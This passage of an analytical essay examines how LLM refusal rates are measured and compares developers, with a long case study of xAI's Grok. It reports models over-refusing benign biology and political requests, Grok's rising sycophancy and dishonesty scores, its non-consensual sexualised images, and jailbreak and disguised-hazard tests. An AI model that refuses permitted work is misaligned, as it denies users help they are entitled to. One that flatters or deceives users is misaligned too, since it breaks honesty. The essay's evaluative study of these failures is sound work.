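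Real models differ in both respects. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, including one that told the model to answer directly and one that told it to refuse anything that might enable harm. The models differed greatly in d′. Changing the system prompt reliably moved the threshold but had little effect on d′, and that effect varied from model to model. All 13 models refused more readily under the prompts that stressed refusing than under those that stressed answering. More detailed instructions also made the models refuse more without reliably making them better at picking out the harmful requests. The evidence is limited for the most capable systems, because the team could afford to test its three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

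The result matters for judging developers because a system prompt is easy to change. A product manager who wants a franker chatbot can move the threshold in an afternoon, whereas better discrimination usually takes training. But discrimination isn't a direct measure of safety culture, because a more capable model probably understands requests better whatever its developer's attitude to safety.

### Why developers cut refusals on purpose

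Needless refusals annoy customers, and in automated work they can do more damage than in a chat. Biologists have begun to let language models run chains of software that predict a protein's structure, design a molecule and simulate the result. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that if the model refuses one step, the whole chain stops. They cite an earlier test of such work in which three of six frontier models refused every task. Developers now compete openly to reduce needless refusals, and claim fewer of them with each new generation of models.

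Some refusals also get in the way of legitimate political speech. The Oversight Board, a panel of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, put seven kinds of political request to ten models from six developers for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). When the Board asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia, so the models were extending restrictions on speech to someone outside the countries that imposed them.

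General caution cannot explain this gap. The models declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions, and refused requests to justify or satirise violence 94% of the time for the permissive group and 92% for the restrictive one. The gap appeared only for criticism and varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of critical requests about permissive jurisdictions and 30% about restrictive ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%. Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the critical requests.

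Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to make a protest flyer on the grounds that it could not make one about any political leader, yet it made one in all five attempts for Donald Trump and all five for King Charles III. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, and the Board says it cannot determine the cause of the pattern. But this inconsistency looks more like a side effect of training than a written Anthropic policy. If so, these refusals are not a sign of care, and removing them would lower the refusal rate without weakening any safeguard.

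On the opinion questions, the Board counted a balanced answer as a refusal when it had asked for a yes or a no, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. At the other extreme, Grok 4 Fast almost never withheld an opinion, and xAI says it aims to "maximize" user control. Both companies may have considered the question carefully and disagreed about what a chatbot should do.

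### Judging the answer instead of the request

A request does not always contain enough information for a model to distinguish a legitimate user from a malicious one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 involving the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request was worded as a neutral engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information. A fireworks technician or a bomber could have sent either version, so even a model with better discrimination could not tell from the request which of them had sent it.

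For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed what it trained the model to judge. Under the older method, the model learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Under the new one, which OpenAI calls safe completion, training rewards or penalises the content of the answer. The model first learns three ways of responding: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s), and multiplies the two:

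reward = h × s

A detailed answer that seriously breaks the rules gets no reward, however helpful it is, because its safety score, s, is 0. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can. For example, if a refusal scored 0.2 for helpfulness and a safe general answer scored 0.7, the general answer would get 3.5 times the reward.

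OpenAI also changed its rules on illicit behaviour. The old policy had the model refuse anything that sought, or looked too much like, advice for wrongdoing. The new one rules out answers that give "meaningful facilitation", meaning that they would materially lower the barrier to doing harm. A user may now get a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions. If the user states a plan to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even when the information itself is harmless.

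Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The second comparison is more informative because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The smaller model with the new training gave safer answers to ambiguous requests, and the two did about equally well on openly malicious and harmless ones. Across the comparisons, the researchers also found that the models with the new training made less severe mistakes and gave more helpful answers. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the model to follow it and used another of its models to grade most of the results. An outsider with a stricter view of what people should be told about car theft might grade the answers differently.

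*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work that tries to produce safe, informative answers instead of bare refusals. A test that sorts replies only into refusals and non-refusals counts a safe, informative answer as a failure to refuse, so a developer that adopts this approach may appear to have weakened its safeguards.

### RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues made the most detailed recent attempt to separate the two kinds of refusal, testing 19 models on biological research in May 2026. Their benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set asks for the same protein-design task and changes mainly the target. One set, for example, asks for a molecule that binds to a human protein (the benign tier), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents (dual-use). Dual-use work has legitimate purposes but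 could also help someone do harm. Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals between tiers should reflect the danger of the target rather than the wording.

Each model received each prompt five times, with a system prompt that told it to be a helpful computational biology assistant and to answer as completely as possible. Three judge models, from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21, sorted the replies by majority vote into five classes: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no meaningful response. The team later added one of NVIDIA's own models to the test and used two other judges to classify its replies. The rates below count both direct and indirect refusals.

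The team also wrote 15 should-refuse controls, prompts so plainly harmful that any careful developer's model should refuse them. Each is an explicit request for usable instructions for making something more harmful, with no mention of a medical or defensive purpose. The team ran each prompt five times on each model, for a total of 75 trials per model.

The table below gives results for eight of the models. Each J is the refusal rate on requests a model should refuse minus the refusal rate on benign prompts. The first J uses the dual-use prompts as the requests a model should refuse, and the second uses the controls.

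| Model | All three tiers | Benign | Dual-use | Controls | J (dual-use) | J (controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 78.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 37.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100.0% | 29.8 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 23.4 | 23.4 |
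| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 13.2 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models. But it refused nearly everything, including 91.5% of the requests about harmless human proteins, so a refusal from Kimi is almost no evidence that a request is dangerous. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J. It refused all 75 control trials and very few benign requests, which is surprising because the Grok line came last in Ma and colleagues' safety averages.

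Low refusal rates are just as ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 both refused less than 8% of the main prompts, so someone who saw only that figure might group them together. On the controls, however, Gemini refused 72 of 75 trials, while Mistral refused only 1, as did DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Gemini therefore combined a low refusal rate with an ability to recognise plain danger, which Mistral did not show.

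A program, rather than the three judges, scored the controls by looking for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of each reply. It would therefore count a reply as a refusal even if the model declined and then supplied the material. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found this problem with GPT-5 mini, whose refusal rate was 32.8% by a similar method but 20.9% according to judges who considered the whole answer. Weidener and colleagues checked their program against the judges on 150 replies and found 97.3% agreement, with no false refusals, but those replies came from the main prompts and not from the controls. Even a fairly large error would not close the gap between 72 refusals and 1.

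#### What J leaves out

The main problem with the benchmark's preferred version of J is that the dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. People who develop treatments for toxins have to work on toxins. A developer might reasonably decide to help these scientists and refuse only requests with a harmful aim, but each answer to a scientist would then count as a missed danger in J. Gemini's results fit that policy well. It scores 92.2 points, among the best, when the controls define what a model should refuse, but a poor 13.2 when the dual-use prompts do. Weidener and colleagues report both versions but base their analysis on the dual-use one because they consider it the harder and more relevant test for biosecurity. They also concede that no qualified expert has checked which of the borderline and dual-use refusals were justified.

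Partial answers are similarly hard to interpret. Gemini gave partial help on 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and nine of the 18 frontier models often gave partial help while refusing fewer than half of these prompts. Some of these replies may be safe completions of the kind OpenAI wants, and others may be full protocols with a warning added. The team did not assess how dangerous the content was, so we can't tell from the results which kind is more common.

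J also depends on the threshold, which affects the comparison between Grok and Claude. Applying the d′ formula to the published rates, with the usual small correction for rates of exactly 100%, gives about 3.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.8 for Grok 4.20. Grok has the better J, but Claude may be better at telling the tiers apart, with a threshold that makes it refuse more. The order is uncertain because a rate of 100% doesn't determine the true value of d′, and because a filter that blocks whole topics doesn't fit the bell-curve model well. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for Kimi and 0.2 for Mistral, so they are about equally bad at telling the tiers apart, even though one refuses almost everything and the other almost nothing.

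Finally, J treats the two errors as equally bad, which few people would accept in biology. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that the dual-use rates apply to harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does better than Grok 4.20 if one harmful answer is worse than about 1,600 needless refusals. A careful developer might well judge it to be that bad for requests that could contribute to a pandemic. However, both models refused all the controls, so Claude's extra refusals would bring no benefit there, however bad a harmful answer is.

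Anthropic's Opus models show how much one company's refusal threshold can change between releases. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had a J of about 67 points, and Opus 4.7 had 23.4. Opus 4.7 refused every prompt its predecessor had refused and 23 more, 21 of them benign. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, not an improvement in safety. They are right that the change hinders scientists, but their test could hardly have shown a benefit, because the earlier versions already refused every dual-use prompt. The stricter setting might stop disguised requests that the benchmark doesn't include. Even if it doesn't, Anthropic's safety culture is unlikely to have weakened by two thirds between two releases, as J did.

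The benchmark's scope and origin are two more reasons for caution. All the prompts concern protein design, so a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests well here may do badly on requests about fraud or suicide. The team works for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company in the field, and researchers who want to use these models for biology have an interest in presenting refusals as a defect. The team has published the main prompts, code and ratings, so others can check much of the work, but it withholds the text of the controls for safety reasons.

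#### The effect of the provider

Weidener and colleagues also examined whether a model's provider predicts its refusals after accounting for the task and risk tier. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% confidence interval is 14.58 to 30.34 after adjusting for repeated use of the same prompts, but 5.70 to 77.55 after adjusting for repeated use of the same models. The wider interval is the right one because the thousands of replies came from only 18 models, just four of them Anthropic's, and so are not independent. The team found no sign that the provider's home region mattered, but it had too few models to rule out a moderate effect.

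The researchers interpret the figure of 21 as an effect of the access route, meaning the whole service through which they reached the model, including any filters around it. They advise against reading it as a measure of how cautious Anthropic has made Claude itself. One reason they give is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the recorded cause "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team's rules assigned that cause automatically whenever a filter blocked a reply. Better evidence is that every Anthropic refusal on the controls was a blocked reply rather than a refusal Claude wrote. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* shows a similar split on ordinary over-refusal prompts, where a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused only another 6.2%.

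The team's test of system prompts suggests the same thing. The team ran a subset of 36 prompts on five models, replacing the usual instructions with four alternatives that ranged from no system prompt to an order to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 points, compared with 26.7 for DeepSeek R1, 35.6 for Mistral Large 3 and 86.7 for Amazon Nova Pro.

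Part of this contrast is an artefact, because Claude Opus 4.7 already refused 97.2% of the subset under the usual instructions and had almost no room to refuse more. Nova Pro and Mistral refused at most 0.6% of the subset until the researchers told them to refuse when in doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a more telling case, since it refused 41.7% of the benign prompts and did not refuse more of them when given that instruction. A filter that ignores the system prompt would behave the same way. However, Sonnet's refusal rate on benign prompts rose to 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher, so the system prompt had some effect.

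For an outsider judging companies, large changes in refusal rate matter more than small ones. Three sentences that any business customer could write or delete raised Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%. Its rate in the main test shows how Amazon's model behaves when nobody has asked it to be careful. It is fair to criticize the default setting for that, but the rate doesn't show that the model can't refuse.

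### Do models that refuse more harmless requests give less harmful help?

If developers mostly moved the threshold for refusing, models with more needless refusals would give less harmful help. Early evidence suggested they did. According to a summary by Weidener and colleagues, safety and over-refusal were positively correlated across 32 models on OR-Bench, a 2024 set of 80,000 prompts for measuring over-refusal. Those models are now old, and current ones score nearly perfectly on several tests of this kind. Two studies from 2026 found no such relationship across their models as a whole.

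Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models using more than seven million replies and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. On OR-Bench, two small models rarely refused harmless prompts but differed widely in safety. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones, while a DeepSeek model refused 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%. The Indian model Airavata did badly on both measures, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones.

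Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability, but 21 models are too few to support so strong a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off could still exist. Their two judge models also disagreed considerably about which answers were harmful, and such noise tends to hide a correlation. Many of the tested models were small or several years old, and none was a frontier system.

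In a larger study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room. The models received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and a harmless rewrite of each. On average, the models complied with 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. Across models, the two rates were again almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.099.

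Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the trade-off was strong, and versions that obeyed fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was −0.893 for Claude and −0.821 for Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions, well above earlier Claude models. The result is tentative because the study included only seven versions from each family, and because Nakao and Takemoto looked within these families only after noticing a pattern in the data. They do not report a similar trade-off for the GPT, Llama or Qwen models.

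Still, detection theory would predict this. Models from different developers differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which can hide any trade-off when all the models are compared together. Successive versions from one developer share much of their training data and many methods, so they may distinguish requests about equally well and differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise found that refusal behaviour was more alike within model families than between them.

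The meaning of a lower refusal rate may therefore depend on which models are compared. If one company's model refuses less than a rival's, that alone is little evidence of which is safer. If a company's new model refuses less than its last one, a higher threshold for refusing may be the likelier explanation, and an assessor should check whether harmful compliance has risen. That explanation can still be wrong, because in OpenAI's controlled comparison of two nearly identical models, the one that learned to give partial answers was both more helpful and safer on ambiguous requests.

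## How much of Grok's record does its permissive persona explain?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a mixed record on safety tests. Its chatbot Grok came last in Ma and colleagues' averages, but a later version, Grok 4.20, had the best J of the 19 models in RefusalBench. xAI deliberately makes Grok permissive, so some of its bad results may simply be the product working as intended. The design explains why Grok swears, writes erotica and takes sides on politics. It explains much less of the rest, because xAI's own rules prohibit some of the worst things Grok has done.

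### xAI's rules for Grok

The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's description of the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, states that Grok should refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law but should not over-refuse sensitive or controversial ones. xAI trains the model on good answers to both harmful and harmless requests. It also runs filters that reject certain classes of request, including those about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and sexual material involving children.

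The policy has changed little since. Grok 4.6, the latest version, came out in August 2026. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), training teaches it to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes, while system prompts steer it towards honesty and away from over-refusal. (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI, which merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026.)

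A rule based on clear intent favours people who don't reveal why they want the answer. A developer can partly fix this by judging the answer as well as the request, as OpenAI does with safe completion (Yuan and colleagues). xAI seems to have borrowed the idea. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports using similar techniques "for certain domains", alongside reinforcement learning on harmful and benign requests to help the model tell them apart. xAI would not need these methods if it only wanted fewer refusals.

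xAI is also fairly open about its system prompts. When business customers use Grok 4 Fast through xAI's programming interface, the company adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy to the system prompt, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). In July 2025 it altered Grok's prompts after a run of bad answers and published the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Meta, by contrast, kept its chatbot standards confidential until a reporter obtained them.

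Grok's permissive persona goes further than its refusal policy. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025) relays a Business Insider investigation in which reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former employees and found that xAI had built modes labelled "sexy" and "unhinged" into Grok.

xAI is not alone in wanting an adult product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, though OpenAI then missed the date. Age verification matters more, and xAI seems to have handled it badly. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested Grok's mobile app, website and account on the social network X. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", partly because of poor age verification. Apple's store rated the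 app as suitable from the age of 13. Grok's persona does not excuse these failings, because it is the reason Grok needs strong age checks.

xAI's recent models are also less about the persona. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Grok 4.5, from July 2026, as a tool for coding and office work more than a consumer chatbot, although Musk still called it "maximally truth-seeking". Results for these models therefore reveal less about how the chatbot with the sexy mode behaves.

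If xAI follows its stated policy, Grok can be expected to swear, write sexual fiction, give blunt opinions and answer many ambiguous requests that a more cautious rival would decline. The policy gives no reason to expect Grok to flatter its users, lie to them or help people who openly plan a crime. It also gives no indication of how thoroughly xAI tests its models.

### The sexualised images

In December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of minors without their consent. DevStyler, a technology site that relays TechCrunch's reporting, puts the total at more than one million. Blasting News' *xAI* (2026) reports that users made thousands within a few hours.

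The European Union opened a formal investigation under its Digital Services Act, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one under British law. California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and India issued a formal order. According to Blasting News, all four objected that xAI's protections were inadequate. These actions are based on what the authorities suspect, so they are weaker evidence than rulings would be. Musk said in January that he was aware of no naked images of minors made by Grok, but that statement does not cover sexualised images of clothed children.

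Grok's permissive persona cannot explain its sexual images of minors. Two months earlier, xAI had listed sexual material involving children among the things its filters should block, so the images were a failure by its own standard. The usual argument for a permissive product, that adults may choose what they see, doesn't justify depicting people without their consent.

Images of undressed adults are a slightly harder case. Someone who uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a bikini states no unlawful intent, and almost all the harm lies in the resulting picture. A rule about the intent behind a request could easily allow this. If it did, the images came partly from a badly designed policy and not only from a failure to enforce a good one. But the harm was easy to foresee, because xAI had chosen to allow sexual content and had built Grok into X, where photographs of real people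 are always available and, as Common Sense Media points out, Grok's output can go viral.

The number of images is limited evidence because outsiders don't know how many requests Grok refused over the same weeks. A million images could be most of what people asked for or a small part of it, and even a good filter lets some requests through. Still, a developer that runs an image tool on its own servers can see what the tool produces and switch it off. OpenAI found the problem with its flattering GPT-4o update and began to withdraw it within about three days. The January images suggest that xAI either wasn't monitoring the tool closely or was slow to act.

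This is the strongest piece of evidence against xAI, and it shows that choice and neglect can both be involved. xAI chose to permit sexual content, which created a risk to other people, and then did too little to control that risk.

### Flattery and dishonesty in Grok 4.1

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and described it as a model with "more natural, fluid dialogue". Its own tests showed that the new model was more sycophantic than Grok 4. In these tests, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, and the model fails if it agrees. Grok 4 did so 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time in the version that reasons before answering and 23% in the version that answers directly.

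A frank persona should have the opposite effect. A chatbot willing to offend should readily correct someone who thinks sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. If a product decision caused the increase, it was probably the decision to make conversation more pleasant, which conflicts with the frankness xAI advertises. OpenAI had publicly made much the same mistake with GPT-4o seven months earlier, so xAI had good reason to watch for it. xAI did run the test and publish the result, which OpenAI had not done before its own launch. However, xAI released the model with these scores and does not discuss the increase in the model card.

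On the MASK honesty benchmark, the dishonesty rate rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for the reasoning version and 46% for the non-reasoning version. The test has 1,000 questions, so the six-point increase is larger than chance would usually produce, but the three-point increase is not.

xAI nevertheless writes in the card that training the model to be honest lowers the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, and makes the same claim about sycophancy. Both claims could be true. Grok 4.1 might have lied even more without the honesty training, while still lying more than Grok 4 did. But xAI gives no figures for a Grok 4.1 without that training, so readers have to take its word for the benefit, and the only comparison it does publish points the other way.

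xAI cannot easily dismiss dishonesty as a matter of taste. In the safety framework it published in December 2025, xAI (2025) lists a tendency to deceive among its models' "concerning propensities", one of three kinds of behaviour that its safety tests cover. There is one way in which the persona could still matter. MASK puts the model in situations where it has a reason to lie, and a chatbot that readily plays characters may say false things in character. xAI later adopted a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a response as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. On that version Grok 4.6 has a dishonesty rate of 1.90%.

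The change in grading is reasonable in principle, since an actor who says he is Napoleon isn't lying, but it makes the two scores impossible to compare. The fall from 49% to 1.90% could mean that Grok became much more honest, that most of the earlier "lies" were role-play, or that the new grading fails to count some real lies. xAI could settle this by grading Grok 4.1 under the new rules or Grok 4.6 under the old ones, but it has published neither. Until it does, the MASK scores don't support either reading of xAI's culture. The sycophancy scores have a similar problem, because xAI now uses an internal test, on which Grok 4.6 scores 0.04%.

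SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* already used MASK-Rectified. It also had a section on "epistemic bias", which the Grok 4.6 card lacks. It is odd for SpaceXAI to drop this test when it markets its model as truth-seeking.

### What xAI tested and disclosed

A permissive persona affects what a model says to users, but it gives a company no reason to test less or withhold the results. xAI's testing and disclosure practices are therefore better evidence of its safety culture than most of Grok's answers.

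xAI began badly. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although in Seoul in May 2024 it had signed commitments to be transparent about its models' capabilities and risks. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety documents, but that xAI appeared to have skipped the document altogether. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". He works for a competitor, but his questions about which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly were fair ones.

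Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI and a director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions. If Hendrycks was right, xAI neglected disclosure more than testing. xAI eventually published a model card dated 20 August, more than a month after the launch.

Just before Grok 4's launch, an earlier Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised for "horrific behavior". After its release, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for its maker's so that it could agree with them. A product designed to encourage provocative opinions might partly explain both problems. But the apology shows that xAI did not intend the first, and the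 second conflicts with xAI's advertising of Grok as an independent truth-seeker. Testing might have caught either problem, but the evidence doesn't show whether xAI failed to look for them or looked and missed them, as careful companies sometimes do.

Disclosure has improved since then. xAI has published cards for later models, and the one for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August, the day the model was released. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI also disclosed an error that few outsiders could have forced it to admit. It had described its refusal test as covering six languages, but while preparing the card it discovered that earlier results came from the English prompts only. In the corrected test, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests in its reasoning version and 5% in its non-reasoning version. xAI warns that these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

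The error had survived through more than one card, so nobody had checked the test settings closely. That matters in practice because models often refuse less reliably in languages other than English. On the other hand, the staff who found the mistake were able to report it publicly, which is what a company with a good safety culture would want. I would count the episode slightly in xAI's favour if it were alone, but

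 together with the missing Grok 4 card it suggests a company that was still learning to do this work properly.

### Grok 4.6 and the biology test

The best evidence for xAI comes from the card for its latest model, Grok 4.6, which compares the model with Grok 4.5 as follows. Lower is better in every row except the two on refusal recall, the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
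|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests in general | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Help after standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Help on StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures on self-harm prompts | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Refusal recall, biology | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Refusal recall, chemistry | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Dishonesty (MASK-Rectified) | 0.67% | 1.90% |

If these figures are roughly right, a developer can tell its model to avoid over-refusal and still have it refuse nearly all seriously harmful requests. That helps xAI's reputation, but it also makes Grok's permissive persona a weaker excuse for any serious failures.

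Some caution is needed because xAI wrote and ran most of these tests itself. Grok 4.6 also did worse than its predecessor on StrongREJECT, self-harm and dishonesty. The biology and chemistry sets include some benign requests, but xAI does not report how many of those the model refused.

xAI's test of hacking requests does give both halves. Grok 4.6 refused none of the benign tasks and helped with 6.9% of the harmful or dual-use ones, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But xAI decided which dual-use requests a model should refuse, so here it benefits from the same confusion of policy with safety that its defenders complain about when Grok scores badly.

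LatchBio, an outside biology software company, tested Grok 4.6 on disguised requests. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes the benchmark, which combines routine tasks from the scientific literature with 46 that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, for example in a mislabelled file. A model has to examine the data to tell the two kinds apart, because one that reacts only to words such as "toxin" will refuse the wrong tasks. Grok refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model exceeded 50% on both.

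This is a good result on a hard test, but it isn't reassuring, because Grok still went along with about two in five of the hidden hazards. With only 46 such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from about 45% to 72%, so the true rate could be below 50%. If every routine task that Grok failed to complete was a refusal, its J is 24 points, far below the 78.7 that Grok 4.20 scored on RefusalBench's undisguised prompts.

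LatchBio attributes the result mainly to the model's intelligence. Nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself, while other companies' systems relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. Intelligence probably isn't the whole explanation, because LatchBio also reports that the version it tested did significantly better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6, which xAI had released less than three weeks before the results appeared. Such a quick change suggests xAI worked on refusals specifically. xAI might have been responding to a real weakness or tuning the model for tests of this kind, and an outsider can't tell which.

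LatchBio does not say whether xAI paid for the work or helped with it. xAI published its own article about the results on the same day, so it evidently knew them in advance. Such advance knowledge is common when a company cooperates with an outside tester, and it does not prove anything improper, but readers should know the terms before treating the test as fully independent.

xAI also states its priorities most clearly in this article. It considers the risk from over-refusal in biology "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use", because refusals can hinder doctors and people who track outbreaks. Many biosecurity specialists would disagree, given how many people a pandemic could kill. But Grok 4.6 is stricter in practice than xAI's statement suggests. On the most sensitive questions in one internal biology test, it refused 90.7% of requests that xAI itself describes as non-malicious.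 If it refused only when bad intent was clear, it would have answered most of them.

None of these results bears directly on the image scandal. Grok 4.6 produces only text, and at its release xAI offered it to programmers and office workers but had not yet added it to the consumer apps or to Grok on X. The good results and the worst failures therefore come largely from different products, and how careful a company is can vary between products.

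### What former employees say

Two former xAI employees told The Verge in February 2026 that the company neglected safety. Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* quotes one of them calling safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because to him safety meant censorship.

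The claim of "zero safety" is an exaggeration if it means that xAI had no safeguards. The company had trained its models to refuse and had built filters, and Grok 4.20 refused every plainly harmful control in RefusalBench a few months later. The claim is more believable as a description of how little influence safety staff had. Both of its sources were anonymous and had recently left xAI, and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration* adds that several departing employees were starting their own companies.

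Musk gave a different reason for the departures. He said he had reorganised xAI to "improve speed of execution", which required parting with some people, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus*. The new structure had four main groups: chatbot and voice, video, coding, and AI agents. None was for safety, though safety staff could work within each. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who left that week, had led both research and safety, according to Nolan (2026) in *X-odus*. Giving both jobs to one person is risky, because the person who wants a model finished also decides whether it is safe to release.

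In a lawsuit filed in California in June 2026, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims that Ba dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on safety. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

According to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, the complaint alleges that Ba told Kim "AI will kill us all anyway" and preferred to release an unsafe model rather than a weak one. It also alleges that Ba misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk intervened. These are one side's claims, and no court is reported to have tested them. Kim filed them days before SpaceX sold shares to the public, when the company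 had most to lose from bad publicity. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, whose director had defended xAI's testing of Grok 4.

Kim and The Verge's sources agree that people who pressed for safety lost arguments at xAI, but they disagree about who was responsible. According to the sources, Musk's dislike of censorship produced both the permissive persona and the weak safeguards, which would make the persona a symptom of the culture. According to Kim, Musk wanted proper testing and Ba ignored him. In that case the persona explains very little, since a company can neglect safety on a coding tool without wanting a provocative chatbot. If Kim's lawsuit gets far enough to make internal messages public, they could show which account is closer to the truth, as such messages did in New Mexico's case against Meta.

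## Why can one model have several refusal rates?

xAI's best results and worst failures came from different products, but even a single model can have very different refusal rates on the same requests. A developer can offer one set of weights to the public behind strict filters and to selected customers without them, or change the system prompt from one app to the next. Weidener and colleagues suspected something similar when they attributed the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models to the access route. If two versions of one company's model refuse at different rates on the same day, a difference in culture between companies can't be the reason.

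### How filters and models combine

Suppose a filter blocks a share f of harmful prompts before they reach the model, and the model refuses a share m of those that get through. A prompt gets an answer only if the filter misses it and the model then accepts it, so the total refusal rate, R, is:

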